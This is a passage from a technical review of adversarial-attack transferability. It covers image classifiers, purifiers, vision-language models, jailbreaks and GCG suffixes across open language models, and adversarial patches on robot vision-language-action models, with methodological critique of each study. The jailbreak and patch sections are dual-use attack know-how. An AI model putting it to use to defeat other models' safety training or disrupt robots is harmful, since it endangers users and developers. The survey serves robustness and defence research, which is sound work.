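Across all the CIFAR-10 sources, including those trained with other methods, transfer at 4/255 correlated more strongly with gradient similarity (0.86 to 0.92, depending on the target) than with smoothness (0.42 to 0.61). At 16/255, the correlations were 0.59 to 0.82 for similarity and 0.70 to 0.77 for smoothness. Smoothness probably matters more for larger perturbations because they move farther from the original image, and the gradient measured there becomes a less reliable guide unless the source is smooth. Together, the two quantities accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer across both datasets.

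Zhang and colleagues designed the combination with SAM to improve both quantities at once. Its success is better evidence for their explanation than the correlations are, because they used that explanation to choose the combination. It also shows that a model can be a good source without robust training.

Robust training of the source, however, has a further advantage against robust targets. Adversarial examples from an ordinary ResNet-18 misled a VGG-16 robustly trained with a budget of 0.05 on 22.5% of images. Examples from a ResNet-18 with the same robust training misled it on 69.6%, and those from a source trained with both SAM and the penalty misled it on 47.1%. Matching the target's training method doesn't always help. Against a target trained on pasted-together images, attacks from a source trained the same way succeeded 54.6% of the time, compared with 79.5% for an ordinary source.

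### The claimed paradox

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025) extended the comparison to more architectures. They robustly trained 36 convolutional networks and transformers on ImageNet, using perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel. For the transfer test, they chose four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. On each source, they altered 2,000 images by up to 16/255 per pixel, using an attack that averages gradients over darkened copies of the image. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means more transfer.

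| | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sources | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust sources | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust training protects a model against direct attack, but it also makes adversarial examples generated from that model more effective against other models. Awad and colleagues call this a paradox and warn that widespread robust training could leave models as a group more vulnerable.

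Comparisons within a column are fair because the targets are the same. Robust sources lowered accuracy more than ordinary sources did, by an extra 6.3 points on ordinary targets and 34.9 points on robust ones. Comparing the columns is harder because robust training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, which the robust targets label correctly only about 65% of the time. If the ordinary targets start at about 80%, as large ImageNet classifiers commonly do, attacks from robust sources lower accuracy by a little over 50 points in both groups, but the robust targets lose a larger share of their starting accuracy, about 80% compared with 67%.

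The transfer attack used a budget of 16/255, eight times the training budget. White-box PGD at 5/255 already reduced the accuracy of all 36 robust networks to between 2.8% and 12.8%, so at 16/255 these targets have almost no robustness for a transfer attack to overcome.

Robust training may not account for the whole advantage of the robust sources. Awad and colleagues trained the robust convolutional networks themselves, without augmentation (random changes to the training images), but took the ordinary networks ready-made from the software library TensorFlow. Zhang and colleagues found that strong augmentation generally makes a network a worse source, so any augmentation in the ready-made networks' training would favour the robust ones.

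Robust sources kept their advantage both within each architecture family and between convolutional networks and transformers. Among ordinary networks, architecture still affected transfer. Attacks transferred well between closely related models, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, which agrees with the effect of a shared backbone in the deepfake detectors.

### The same architecture with different training

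Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Across seven attacks, examples made on the ordinary network misled the robust one on 0.4% to 2.2% of images, and examples made on the robust network misled the ordinary one on 1.4% to 6.4%. Sharing an architecture therefore did little to help examples transfer in either direction.

Changing the source model gives the clearest evidence that training can matter more than architecture. PGD examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, while those made on a robust ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B or Swin-B fooled it on about 7%. The target, attack and budget were the same throughout. All of these rates are low, partly because the target resists even white-box attacks.

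Across the 12 ordered pairs of the four robust classifiers, PGD attacks transferred at rates from 1.4% to 13.6%, averaging 5.8%. The average normalised rate was about 18%. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the average transfer rate was 37.2%.

OPS, the specialised attack that transferred best between ordinary classifiers, averaged 5.9% between robust ones at 4/255, almost the same as PGD. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer between robust models comes from shared weaknesses and depends little on the attack's design, but the design still matters. OPS was much weaker than PGD as a white-box attack on these models, succeeding on 4.4% to 17.4% of images, compared with 14.2% to 42.0% for PGD, so a larger share of its successes transferred. At 16/255, it also transferred better than PGD, averaging 48.5%.

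They also compared the models' sensitivity pixel by pixel, marking whether increasing each pixel value would raise the loss, lower it or hardly affect it. The resulting maps had almost nothing in common when either model in a pair was an ordinary classifier, but agreed somewhat between robust classifiers of different architectures.

### Purifiers in front of one classifier

A purifier tries to remove adversarial patterns from an image before it reaches a classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers, each in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. Three use filtering or JPEG compression, and five use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then reconstruct it. The researchers made adversarial examples using gradients through another diffusion purifier and the ResNet-50, then tested them against all eight purifiers with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

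The transfer rates ranged from 58.0% to 96.2% and averaged 80.4%. That average includes the undefended ResNet-50, which the examples fooled 87.6% of the time. The average was 79.5% for the eight purifiers and 72.6% for the five diffusion purifiers alone. Ordinary PGD, which does not account for purification, averaged 16.5% on the eight purifiers.

The purifiers also caused errors on 2.2% to 13.0% of unaltered images. Even if all of those errors count as successful attacks, they explain only about seven points of the 79.5%. Image damage probably doesn't explain the rest, because a targeted version of the attack at 16/255 produced the target label 80.9% of the time on average.

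Every defence used the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had its exact weights, so the pattern had to transfer to a different purifier but not to a different classifier. An attacker who has to guess both parts faces a harder task, so these rates, including the 80.4%, don't estimate how often that attacker would succeed.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable. When they made the adversarial examples through a simple averaging filter instead, four of the five diffusion purifiers failed on only 7.4% to 13.2% of images. The choice of source purifier therefore strongly affects transfer, but this result doesn't show how much transfer would remain if each purifier were paired with a different classifier.

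### Changing only the vision encoder

The same researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 with four vision encoders, keeping its projector and 7-billion-parameter language model fixed. The encoders were the ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 and three robust versions of it, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. The attacks were end-to-end and untargeted, and succeeded if the VLM answered a question about the image incorrectly. The table gives success rates at 4/255, with those at 16/255 in brackets. Where source and target are the same, the attack is white-box.

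| Source encoder | CLIP as target | FARE as target | TeCoA as target | SimCLIP as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% (39.6%) | 0.0% (0.4%) | 0.6% (0.8%) | 0.0% (0.4%) |
| FARE | 2.2% (31.0%) | 13.8% (34.6%) | 7.0% (25.0%) | 11.6% (33.4%) |
| TeCoA | 0.8% (28.2%) | 6.4% (34.6%) | 13.8% (35.8%) | 6.2% (34.8%) |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% (29.8%) | 11.8% (32.6%) | 6.0% (23.8%) | 12.8% (33.2%) |

Adversarial examples made with ordinary CLIP almost never misled a VLM with a robust encoder, even at 16/255. Between robust encoders, transfer rates at 4/255 were low in absolute terms but were 43% to 91% of the white-box rates on the same targets. FARE and SimCLIP, whose robust training used no labels, transferred best to each other.

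Everything after the encoder is identical, so the differences within a column must come from the source's encoder. The robust encoders all started from ordinary CLIP's weights, which could help attacks transfer between them. But adversarial examples made on ordinary CLIP hardly transferred to the robust encoders, so shared starting weights are not enough for attacks to transfer.

The experiment can't predict transfer between two complete VLMs. All four encoders have to produce vectors that LLaVA's projector can use, and every wrong vector then reaches the same language model. In separately built VLMs, the projector and language model may respond differently to the same error. The test also counted any wrong answer, so it provides little evidence about attacks meant to produce a particular output.

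### Allowing for the target's robustness

In all four studies, adversarial examples from ordinary models transferred poorly to robust models, and those from robust models transferred better. The studies appear to disagree about how vulnerable robust models are to each other. Attacks between robust models reduced accuracy to 13.2% in Awad and colleagues' test, while PGD succeeded on an average of 5.8% of images in the test by Wang, Zheng and colleagues.

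Most of this gap comes from the attack's budget and the targets' resistance. For the five targets whose exact architecture Awad and colleagues name, white-box PGD at 4/255 removes about 70% to 81% of the correct answers. The same budget misled the other group's robust classifiers on only 14% to 42% of images. Those classifiers were also much more vulnerable to adversarial examples made on one another at 16/255, the budget that Awad and colleagues used. The two results are compatible, but they can't be reconciled exactly because the attacks and the choice of images differed.

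For ordinary targets, the results are also compatible with transfer peaking at light robust training. Awad and colleagues found that robust sources beat ordinary ones, but they used only one training budget, so a smaller one might have worked better. Their budget of 2/255 per pixel allows a perturbation of Euclidean length 3 on a standard ImageNet image. That is 30 times the training budget at which transfer to convolutional targets peaked in Springer and colleagues' experiments.

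## Correlation studies: does similarity between two models predict transfer?

Controlled experiments cover only models that researchers can train or modify themselves. In a correlation study, researchers instead take many existing models, score how similar each pair is, and check whether attacks transfer more often between more similar models. If they do, a developer could estimate how vulnerable a new model is to transferred attacks by comparing it with public models, without running any attacks.

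### Three scores for similarity

Most of these studies compare the models' internal vectors. The researcher gives both models the same N inputs and, for each input i, records a vector xᵢ from the first model and yᵢ from the second. A representation similarity score then measures how alike the two sets of vectors are.

The simplest score is the average cosine:

average cosine = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ · yᵢ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖)

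It compares the vectors entry by entry, so both models' vectors must have the same length.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each model relates the inputs to one another. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average vector and then takes the dot product of every pair of inputs' vectors, which gives a table with N rows and N columns. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each table read as one long list of numbers. *MIPIC* (2026) gives the general formula, which simplifies to

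CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH))

K and L are the tables of dot products before centring, H is the matrix that subtracts the averages, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The third score, mutual nearest neighbours, uses only which inputs lie close together. For each model, the researcher links every input to the k other inputs with the closest vectors. The score is the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one.

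In the following example, three models each turn four inputs into vectors with two entries. Model B's vectors are Model A's rotated by 90 degrees. Model C's vectors are Model A's with the first entry divided by 3 and the second multiplied by 3.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Input 2 | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) |
| Input 3 | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) | (−1, 3) |
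| Input 4 | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) | (−1, −3) |
| Average cosine with A | | 0 | 0.60 |
| CKA with A | | 1 | 0.22 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours with A (k = 1) | | 1 | 0 |

The first row of Model A's dot products is (10, 8, −8, −10) and Model C's is (10, −8, 8, −10). The cosine between these two rows is 72/328, or 0.22, and the other pairs of rows give the same value. Input 1's nearest neighbour is input 2 in Models A and B, but input 3 in Model C.

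Rotating one model's internal space doesn't change CKA or mutual nearest neighbours, but it can change the average cosine. Other reversible changes can affect CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of models in which a linear formula predicts one model's vectors perfectly from the other's, yet CKA approaches zero.

If later layers undo the changes in Models B and C, all three models give identical outputs. The earlier result for such networks then implies that attacks on the input transfer perfectly, even between A and C, whose CKA is low. Attacks on the internal vectors can still fail to transfer, even between A and B, whose CKA is 1.

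Gupta and colleagues found the same difference between ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Attacks on the pixels worked almost as well on the other networks as on the source, but attacks on internal vectors transferred poorly, except for some on the first layer. A similarity score that ignores rotation is therefore the better choice for ordinary attacks on the input.

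Even a perfect similarity score wouldn't guarantee that attacks on the input transfer. Researchers usually calculate the score from unaltered inputs, and two models that represent those inputs similarly may respond differently to altered ones. The layers after the one measured can also turn similar vectors into different answers.

### Twenty convolutional networks

In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared 20 convolutional ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, several VGGs and ResNets, and three DenseNets. They calculated CKA between the layers of each pair of networks and averaged the results into one score. They also calculated a version that compared only layers at similar relative depths. For each source network and each of 14 attacks, they measured how strongly similarity correlated with the success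 of the transferred attack.

No attack showed a consistent correlation across the networks. There were signs of a correlation when the source was AlexNet, a VGG or a DenseNet, but none when it was a ResNet or a RegNet. Some correlations exceeded 0.8, but Klause and Bunzel found no clear pattern when they plotted the data. With AlexNet as the source, for example, the success rates differed by only seven points.

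The study used the absolute value of each correlation, so a result of 0.8 could mean that attacks transferred less between similar networks. Network size could produce this negative correlation. CKA similarity was lower between networks with very different numbers of layers, and large networks were more vulnerable to transferred attacks. For a small source such as AlexNet, large networks would therefore tend to be both the least similar targets and the easiest to mislead.

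This is weak evidence against a link between similarity and transfer, partly because the networks' similarity scores varied so little (mean 0.45, standard deviation 0.05) that a correlation would be hard to detect.

The study's success rates also raise doubts about how it counted successes. Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the network they were made for, but ten of the 14 attacks had a higher average on other networks. Targeted PGD transferred at 75% and untargeted PGD at 46%, whereas other studies find that targeted attacks transfer far less often than untargeted ones.

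Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree, a model that predicts by applying a series of simple tests to its inputs, to estimate transfer from the similarity score and the two networks' numbers of layers. For targeted black-box attacks, 96% of its predictions on held-out pairs were within one percentage point of the measured value. For all untargeted attacks together, 3.6% were, and the tree did worse than always predicting the average.

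The tree could have reached the 96% figure by learning how vulnerable each target usually is, so the result doesn't show that similarity predicts transfer. The number of layers largely identifies a network, and the networks in the held-out pairs also appeared in the training pairs. A fairer test would hold out every pair that involves a particular network.

Gradient similarity between two models has predicted transfer better than CKA on unaltered images, especially for small perturbations, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with robust training. Gradients describe how a model responds when its input changes, which CKA on unaltered images does not measure.

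### Transfer as the measure of similarity

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned the question round and used transfer to measure how similar two models are. Their score, SAT, takes the images that both models classify correctly, averages the transfer rates in the two directions, and takes the natural logarithm:

SAT = ln(average transfer rate in percent)

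A small minimum value avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If attacks transfer from A to B at 20% and from B to A at 10%, the average is 15% and SAT is ln 15, or about 2.71. The maximum SAT is ln 100, or about 4.61.

Hwang and colleagues calculated SAT for every pair among 69 ImageNet classifiers, using PGD with a budget of 8/255 on a sample of 5,000 images. They chose models with accuracies between 79% and 83%, so large differences in accuracy can't explain the results. They also trained or collected many versions of two architectures, ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer ViT-S. The figures in brackets below are approximate transfer rates, converted from the average scores.

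| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as augmentation or learning without labels | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average SAT across the 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture makes models differ more than training does. Of the 13 design features they examined, the basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most for SAT.

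The 69 models also differ in training, so architecture may not explain the whole drop to 15%. But Hwang and colleagues excluded models with unusual training, such as those trained on extra data, while the ResNet-50 comparison includes some of these. This makes it more plausible that architecture explains much of the drop.

The result agrees with the AutoAttack experiment on deepfake detectors, where a shared backbone mattered most. Hwang and colleagues found that SAT depended little on the attack, since its PGD and AutoAttack versions correlated at 0.98 for eight of the models. This may not hold for every attack, because the ranking on the deepfake detectors was different under CW-EOT.

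Using SAT to explain transfer would be circular, because two models have a high SAT only if attacks transfer between them. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for architectural similarity to check such a score against.

A model's design features can be listed without attacking it, so the analysis of those features isn't circular. Another independent check is whether SAT predicts something other than transfer. Hwang and colleagues averaged the outputs of two models at a time and measured how much this reduced errors. Across 2,346 pairs, the correlation between SAT and the reduction was −0.32, meaning that less similar models tended to gain more from averaging. SAT therefore captures something beyond transfer, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in error reduction.

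### Twenty language models

The usual attack on language models in these studies is a text jailbreak, which can change the input much more than a faint pattern changes an image.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 10,329 inputs, which combined 33 existing jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests, ten times each. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the request.

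Repeated answers matter because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. For nearly one in five inputs, the scores of the ten answers ranged from 0 to 1. Angell and colleagues define a jailbreak's strength as its average score on the source model. They count it as successful on the target if the best of the ten answers scores at least 0.5, which makes success more likely than with a single attempt.

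They then measured how well strength on the source predicts success on the target, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, the same measure as the deepfake detectors' AUC):

AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ · P(s₁ = s₀)

Here s₁ is the source strength of a randomly chosen input that succeeds on the target, and s₀ is the source strength of a randomly chosen input that fails on the target. A value of 1 means that every successful input was stronger on the source than every failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

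AUROC measures how well an input's strength on the source model predicts whether it works on the target, not the share of inputs that transfer. Suppose 400 of 1,000 inputs work on the source, and the target complies only with the ten strongest. The AUROC is 1, although only 2.5% of the 400 transfer. If another target complies with 900 of the 1,000 inputs regardless of their strength on the source, about 90% of the 400 transfer, but the AUROC is only 0.5. Strong transfer in this study therefore means that the two models are vulnerable to the same inputs, relative to their overall vulnerability.

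Angell and colleagues measured similarity using mutual nearest neighbours, with k = 100 on 10,000 harmless prompts. A score of 0.5 means that two models share two-thirds of each prompt's neighbours on average, while unrelated models would score about 0.005. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs but give only 190 distinct points to compare, because the similarity score is the same in both directions and Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both.

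No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. In this sample, similarity looks sufficient for strong transfer but not necessary. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues also found that making two models more similar through further training increased transfer between them.

The evidence that high similarity is sufficient for transfer rests on few pairs, because scores above 0.5 were rare and only those pairs could have provided a counterexample. Angell and colleagues also chose to measure similarity at 80% of each model's depth because that depth predicted transfer best, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would on new models.

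### Family, size and shared data

Two models from the same family often share training data, design and safety training. Any of these could make their internal vectors similar and also make them vulnerable to the same prompts, without the similarity itself causing transfer.

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AnchorRep* by separating model pairs within a family from pairs across families. They used 13 models from three families, excluding outliers, and GCG, an attack that searches for a string to add to a request. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they measured how often the attacks succeeded on the target model.

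Within families, CKA and transfer had a rank correlation of 0.91. Across families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have less transfer. Three other similarity scores also had positive correlations with transfer within families (0.57 to 0.74) and negative ones across them (−0.30 to −0.69).

These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that similarity predicts transfer. Developers who want to know whether attacks on another company's model also threaten their own model need the comparison across families, where a high similarity score would be misleading.

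Even the correlation of 0.91 may partly reflect differences between families, because it pools pairs from all three. If one family's models are unusually alike and also unusually easy to jailbreak, its pairs will score high on both measures. Calculating the correlation separately for each family would avoid this.

Model family could also explain much of the tighter relationship among large models in Angell and colleagues' study. Only six of their models have at least 14 billion parameters, which gives 15 pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and two are Qwen 2.5 models, so four of the 15 pairs consist of closely related models. If those four pairs have the highest similarity and the highest AUROC, they could account for much of the upward slope.

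Model size could also be a common cause of similarity and transfer. Some of the fixed jailbreaks encode the request, for example in base64, which a small model may be unable to read. Two large models could comply with the same inputs because both can decode them, and they may also represent ordinary prompts similarly. But size alone doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the correlation between similarity and transfer became stronger when Angell and colleagues left out the smaller models.

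Shared training data are harder to rule out because developers rarely publish full lists of what they used. Wertheizer and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies overlapping training data as a cause of both similarity and transfer.

An experiment that changes similarity is less exposed to these problems. Wertheizer and colleagues trained five language models so that their vectors for harmful prompts became less similar, as measured by CKA, to those of one other model. After this training, attacks transferred from other models succeeded at most 1.1% of the time, compared with up to 36% before.

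But the training also included a term that pushed the model towards refusing. Attacks computed directly on the retrained models also became less successful in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model. The training therefore made the models harder to attack in general, which would reduce transfer whether or not similarity plays a part. Training that raises similarity has the same problem, because it changes the model's behaviour as well as its internal vectors.

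### Pairs that share a model

As with the deepfake detectors, the pairs in these studies are not independent. In Angell and colleagues' study, each model belongs to 19 of the 190 distinct pairs, so one model that is unusually easy to jailbreak can shift the results for all 19.

Twenty models form 190 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because they share models. At the usual 5% level, a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be significant with 190 independent points, and about 0.44 with 20. The right threshold for the 190 pairs depends on how strongly they are related, but treating them as independent makes chance correlations more likely to appear significant. Deleting one model at a time, as Mamede and colleagues did, gives a more realistic margin of error.

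In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four language models. They mainly asked whether a suffix made for one request also works for another on the same model. This gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model, but many of them share a suffix or a request.

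They therefore used a mixed-effects regression, which gives each request and each suffix its own baseline. If almost any suffix gets a model to comply with a request, that request then doesn't count as thousands of separate pieces of evidence.

The cosine similarity of two requests predicted transfer only weakly. It explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, while the full regression, including the separate baselines, explained 61% to 79%. For Vicuna, one similarity measure had a highly significant effect but explained almost none of the variation. With so many combinations, even an effect too small to matter can be statistically significant.

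A better predictor was how far the suffix moved the model's internal vector away from its refusal direction (the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts). A regression that combined this shift with two related measures explained 19% to 69% of the variation before counting the baselines. But the shift is measured on the same request and suffix whose outcome it predicts, so it is more useful for explaining how a successful attack works than for identifying which models share weaknesses.

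Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between two of the models, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Suffixes made on Llama transferred to Qwen much better than suffixes made on Qwen transferred to Llama. CKA, mutual nearest neighbours and the average cosine give a pair of models the same score in both directions, so they cannot explain this difference. A regression with separate baselines for each source and each target could account for it, and would show whether similarity predicts transfer beyond those baselines.

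## Experiments across tasks, questions and prompts

In most experiments so far, the source and target models perform the same task. The target can also be a separately trained model that performs a different task, such as finding objects instead of classifying whole images. Or it can be the source model itself, either retrained for a new task or given a different question about the altered image.

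### From classifiers to detectors

In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) tested whether images altered using ImageNet classifiers also mislead object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, and segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a category. They altered the images using VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested them on five detectors and two segmentation models.

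Lu and colleagues' own attack, dispersion reduction, uses no labels or classification loss. It changes the image to reduce the standard deviation of one middle layer's outputs in the source model, making them more uniform. They reasoned that the earlier layers of different vision models detect similar simple patterns. Making the outputs more uniform should therefore leave later layers with little information to use, whatever the model's task.

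They support this with a simplified model in which a later layer computes the score for the correct answer as w · a, where a is a vector of internal features and w a vector of weights. A small step that reduces the standard deviation of a lowers the score in proportion to

Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

The covariance is positive when the most active features also have the largest weights, which is typical when a model recognises an object. For example, with features (9, 1) and weights (1, 0), the score is 9, and evening out the features to (5, 5) lowers it to 5. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the covariance is zero and the score is 5 both before and after the change.

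Lu and colleagues tested attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images. They compared each target's output on the altered image with its output on the original, so an attack with no effect would score 100. For detection they used mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the detector finds each object, names it correctly and places the box accurately. For segmentation they used mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between two sets of regions divided by their combined area. The averages below cover all sources and targets, with 100 steps for every attack. DIM is the DI transformation with momentum, and TI-DIM adds the TI transformation to DIM.

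| Attack | Detection (relative mAP) | Segmentation (relative mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.3 | 22.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 11.5 | 20.7 |
| DIM | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| TI-DIM | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Dispersion reduction | 7.4 | 16.9 |

Even plain PGD, which uses a classification loss, removed most of the agreement with the original output. The choice of attack matters less than the paper's averages suggest. Those averages combine 20-step and 100-step versions of the older attacks but include only a 100-step version of dispersion reduction. Dispersion reduction therefore leads by 3.8 points in detection, compared with 2.1 points when every attack has 100 steps.

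These results show that changing the task doesn't protect a model at this budget. They don't show how much of the damage comes from shared weaknesses, because Lu and colleagues included no noise baseline. Both scores also penalise the target for a slightly displaced box or region, even if it still recognises the object.

Scores varied more between detectors than between attacks. Depending on the source classifier, dispersion reduction left Faster R-CNN with a score of 1.2 to 4.5 and YOLOv3 with 17.0 to 21.1. Faster R-CNN uses a ResNet-50 backbone, and YOLOv3 uses DarkNet-53. Similarity to the source classifiers might explain part of this gap, since detectors commonly start from a network trained on ImageNet. However, a detector with a small MobileNet backbone did about as badly as RetinaNet, which has a ResNet-50.

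### Attack transfer and useful knowledge

Developers often retrain a network from one task for use on another. If the features it has learned are useful for both tasks, models for the two tasks may also share weaknesses. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this link in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*.

They measure knowledge transfer by keeping the source network fixed and training a new linear layer on top of it for the target task. A lower loss means that more of the source's knowledge is useful. For attacks, their first measure resembles the normalised transfer rate, but it uses the size of the change in the target's output instead of the number of errors:

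α₁ = average of (output change from the transferred attack / output change from a white-box attack)

Their second measure, α₂, is high if the directions in which the two models' outputs move vary together from one image to the next. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

An example from the paper shows why α₁ alone is not enough. One model computes x², and another computes x² for positive x and −x² for negative x, with x between −1 and 1. Any small change to x changes both outputs by the same size, so attacks transfer perfectly and α₁ is 1. But the outputs move in the same direction only for positive x and in opposite directions for negative x, which makes α₂ zero, and no linear layer on top of one model can reproduce the other.

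The proof has three steps:

1. Extended versions of α₁ and α₂, which cover weaker directions of attack as well as the strongest one, determine how closely a linear layer on one model can match the other's gradients.
2. If the functions involved are smooth, closely matched gradients imply closely matched outputs, and the reverse also holds. Either conclusion may apply only to slightly different data.
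3. Matching the outputs of a model trained for the target task is nearly as good as learning the task itself. The two losses differ by at most that model's own error.

The two models can have outputs of different lengths, so the theory covers transfer between tasks. But like the gradient formula for transfer, it assumes that perturbations are small enough for the outputs to change linearly.

The experiments on real images and text cover only classification. In one, Liang and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and retrained them for STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. They measured α₁ with attacks made on a ResNet-18 trained directly on STL-10.

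| Network | Accuracy after retraining | α₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.3% | 0.346 |
| LeNet | 45.7% | 0.324 |
| AlexNet | 55.1% | 0.337 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.6% | 0.538 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 0.614 |

The two ResNets have the highest values in both columns, but the attacks came from a ResNet, so similar architecture could explain their high α₁. Among the other three networks, accuracy nearly doubles while α₁ stays about the same.

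Another experiment avoids this problem by using only ResNet-18s. Liang and colleagues trained five of them on CIFAR-10 subsets with different proportions of animals and vehicles, then attacked a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10 vehicles. As the source data became more like the target data, accuracy after retraining rose from 45.0% to 81.8%. Consistent with the theory, α₁ also rose, but only slightly, from 0.310 to 0.358.

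The paper reports correlations between α₁ and the loss after retraining of −0.51 for the five architectures and −0.06 for the five subsets. The theory predicts a negative correlation, but the one for the subsets is close to zero. How well a network's knowledge transfers to a new task is therefore a poor predictor of how well attacks transfer.

### A robot controller that inherits a VLM

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a robot's next movement. Developers usually make a VLA by training an existing VLM further on recordings of robots. OpenVLA, for example, has a new task but inherits its architecture and starting weights from Prismatic-7B, a VLM with two vision encoders and a Llama 2 language model.

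*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether attacks made on the ancestor VLM also work on the VLA. Each attack uses an adversarial patch, a small square that replaces 5% of the image. The patch's pixels can take any value, so the results aren't comparable with those for faint perturbations over the whole image. The same patch also has to work across different images, instructions and positions.

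They made patches with three objectives. The first pushes the image vectors output by the VLM's projector away from their original values. The second weakens the representations of relevant objects, attributes and spatial relations in a middle layer of the language model, and the third combines the other two. They then placed the patches at random positions in OpenVLA's camera view in LIBERO, a robot simulator, and ran 500 trials in each of four task groups. The ranges below cover all three objectives.

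| Patch | Task success | Difference from random patch (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | +19.77 |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 0 |
| Plain grey | 48.15% | −0.83 |
| Made on PaliGemma-3B | 48.73% to 49.80% | −0.25 to +0.82 |
| Made on LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.78% to 44.90% | −5.20 to −4.08 |
| Made on Prismatic-7B | 33.20% to 41.40% | −15.78 to −7.58 |

Even a plain grey square lowers OpenVLA's task success by about 20 points. The most effective Prismatic patch lowers it by 35.55 points, but a random patch accounts for 56% of that fall, so only the remaining 15.78 points are evidence that the attack transfers. For the most effective LLaVA patch, the random patch accounts for 79% of the fall. If the 2,000 trials behind each average were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two averages would be about 3 points, so the LLaVA patches have only a small effect beyond that of a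 random patch.

LLaVA-1.5 and OpenVLA both have language models derived from Llama 2, but their vision encoders differ. Pang and colleagues conclude that a shared language model isn't enough for strong transfer. The comparison with Prismatic doesn't show that the encoder causes the difference in transfer, because Prismatic and OpenVLA also share a projector and the exact starting weights of their language models.

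The attacker doesn't need images from the robot's own surroundings. The combined patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate to 32.90% when Pang and colleagues made it with real-world robot images, and to 33.20% when they used images from the simulator. Patches made on Prismatic also worked on UniVLA, another of its descendants. The combined patch lowered UniVLA's success rate to 45.95%, compared with 67.55% for a random patch.

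They report that the attack is strongest on tasks that require locating an object precisely and weakest on long tasks. Compared with a random patch, the combined patch lowered success by 27.2 points on the spatial tasks and 8.3 points on the long ones. But with a random patch, OpenVLA completed 66.2% of the spatial tasks and only 21.5% of the long ones, so the relative reductions were similar, at 41% and 39%. The difference in points may only reflect OpenVLA's higher baseline success on the spatial tasks.

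Adversarial patches made on one model may not transfer to a model derived from it. The vision-language-action model π0.5 is built on PaliGemma-3B, yet patches made on PaliGemma lowered its success rate only to between 92.2% and 93.9%, compared with 94.6% for a random patch and 96.6% for no patch. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because robot training changed many of the inherited weights, and because π0.5 generates movements by repeatedly removing noise from a draft, which may smooth out the patch's effect.

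They didn't test these explanations separately, and π0.5 may simply be harder to disturb. It uses two camera views, and a random patch in each lowers its success rate by only 2 points. A patch made by attacking OpenVLA's predicted movements lowered π0.5's success rate to 82.9%, a larger drop than any patch made on π0.5's own ancestor caused. Without a white-box attack on π0.5, we can't tell how much of its resistance is specific to transferred attacks.

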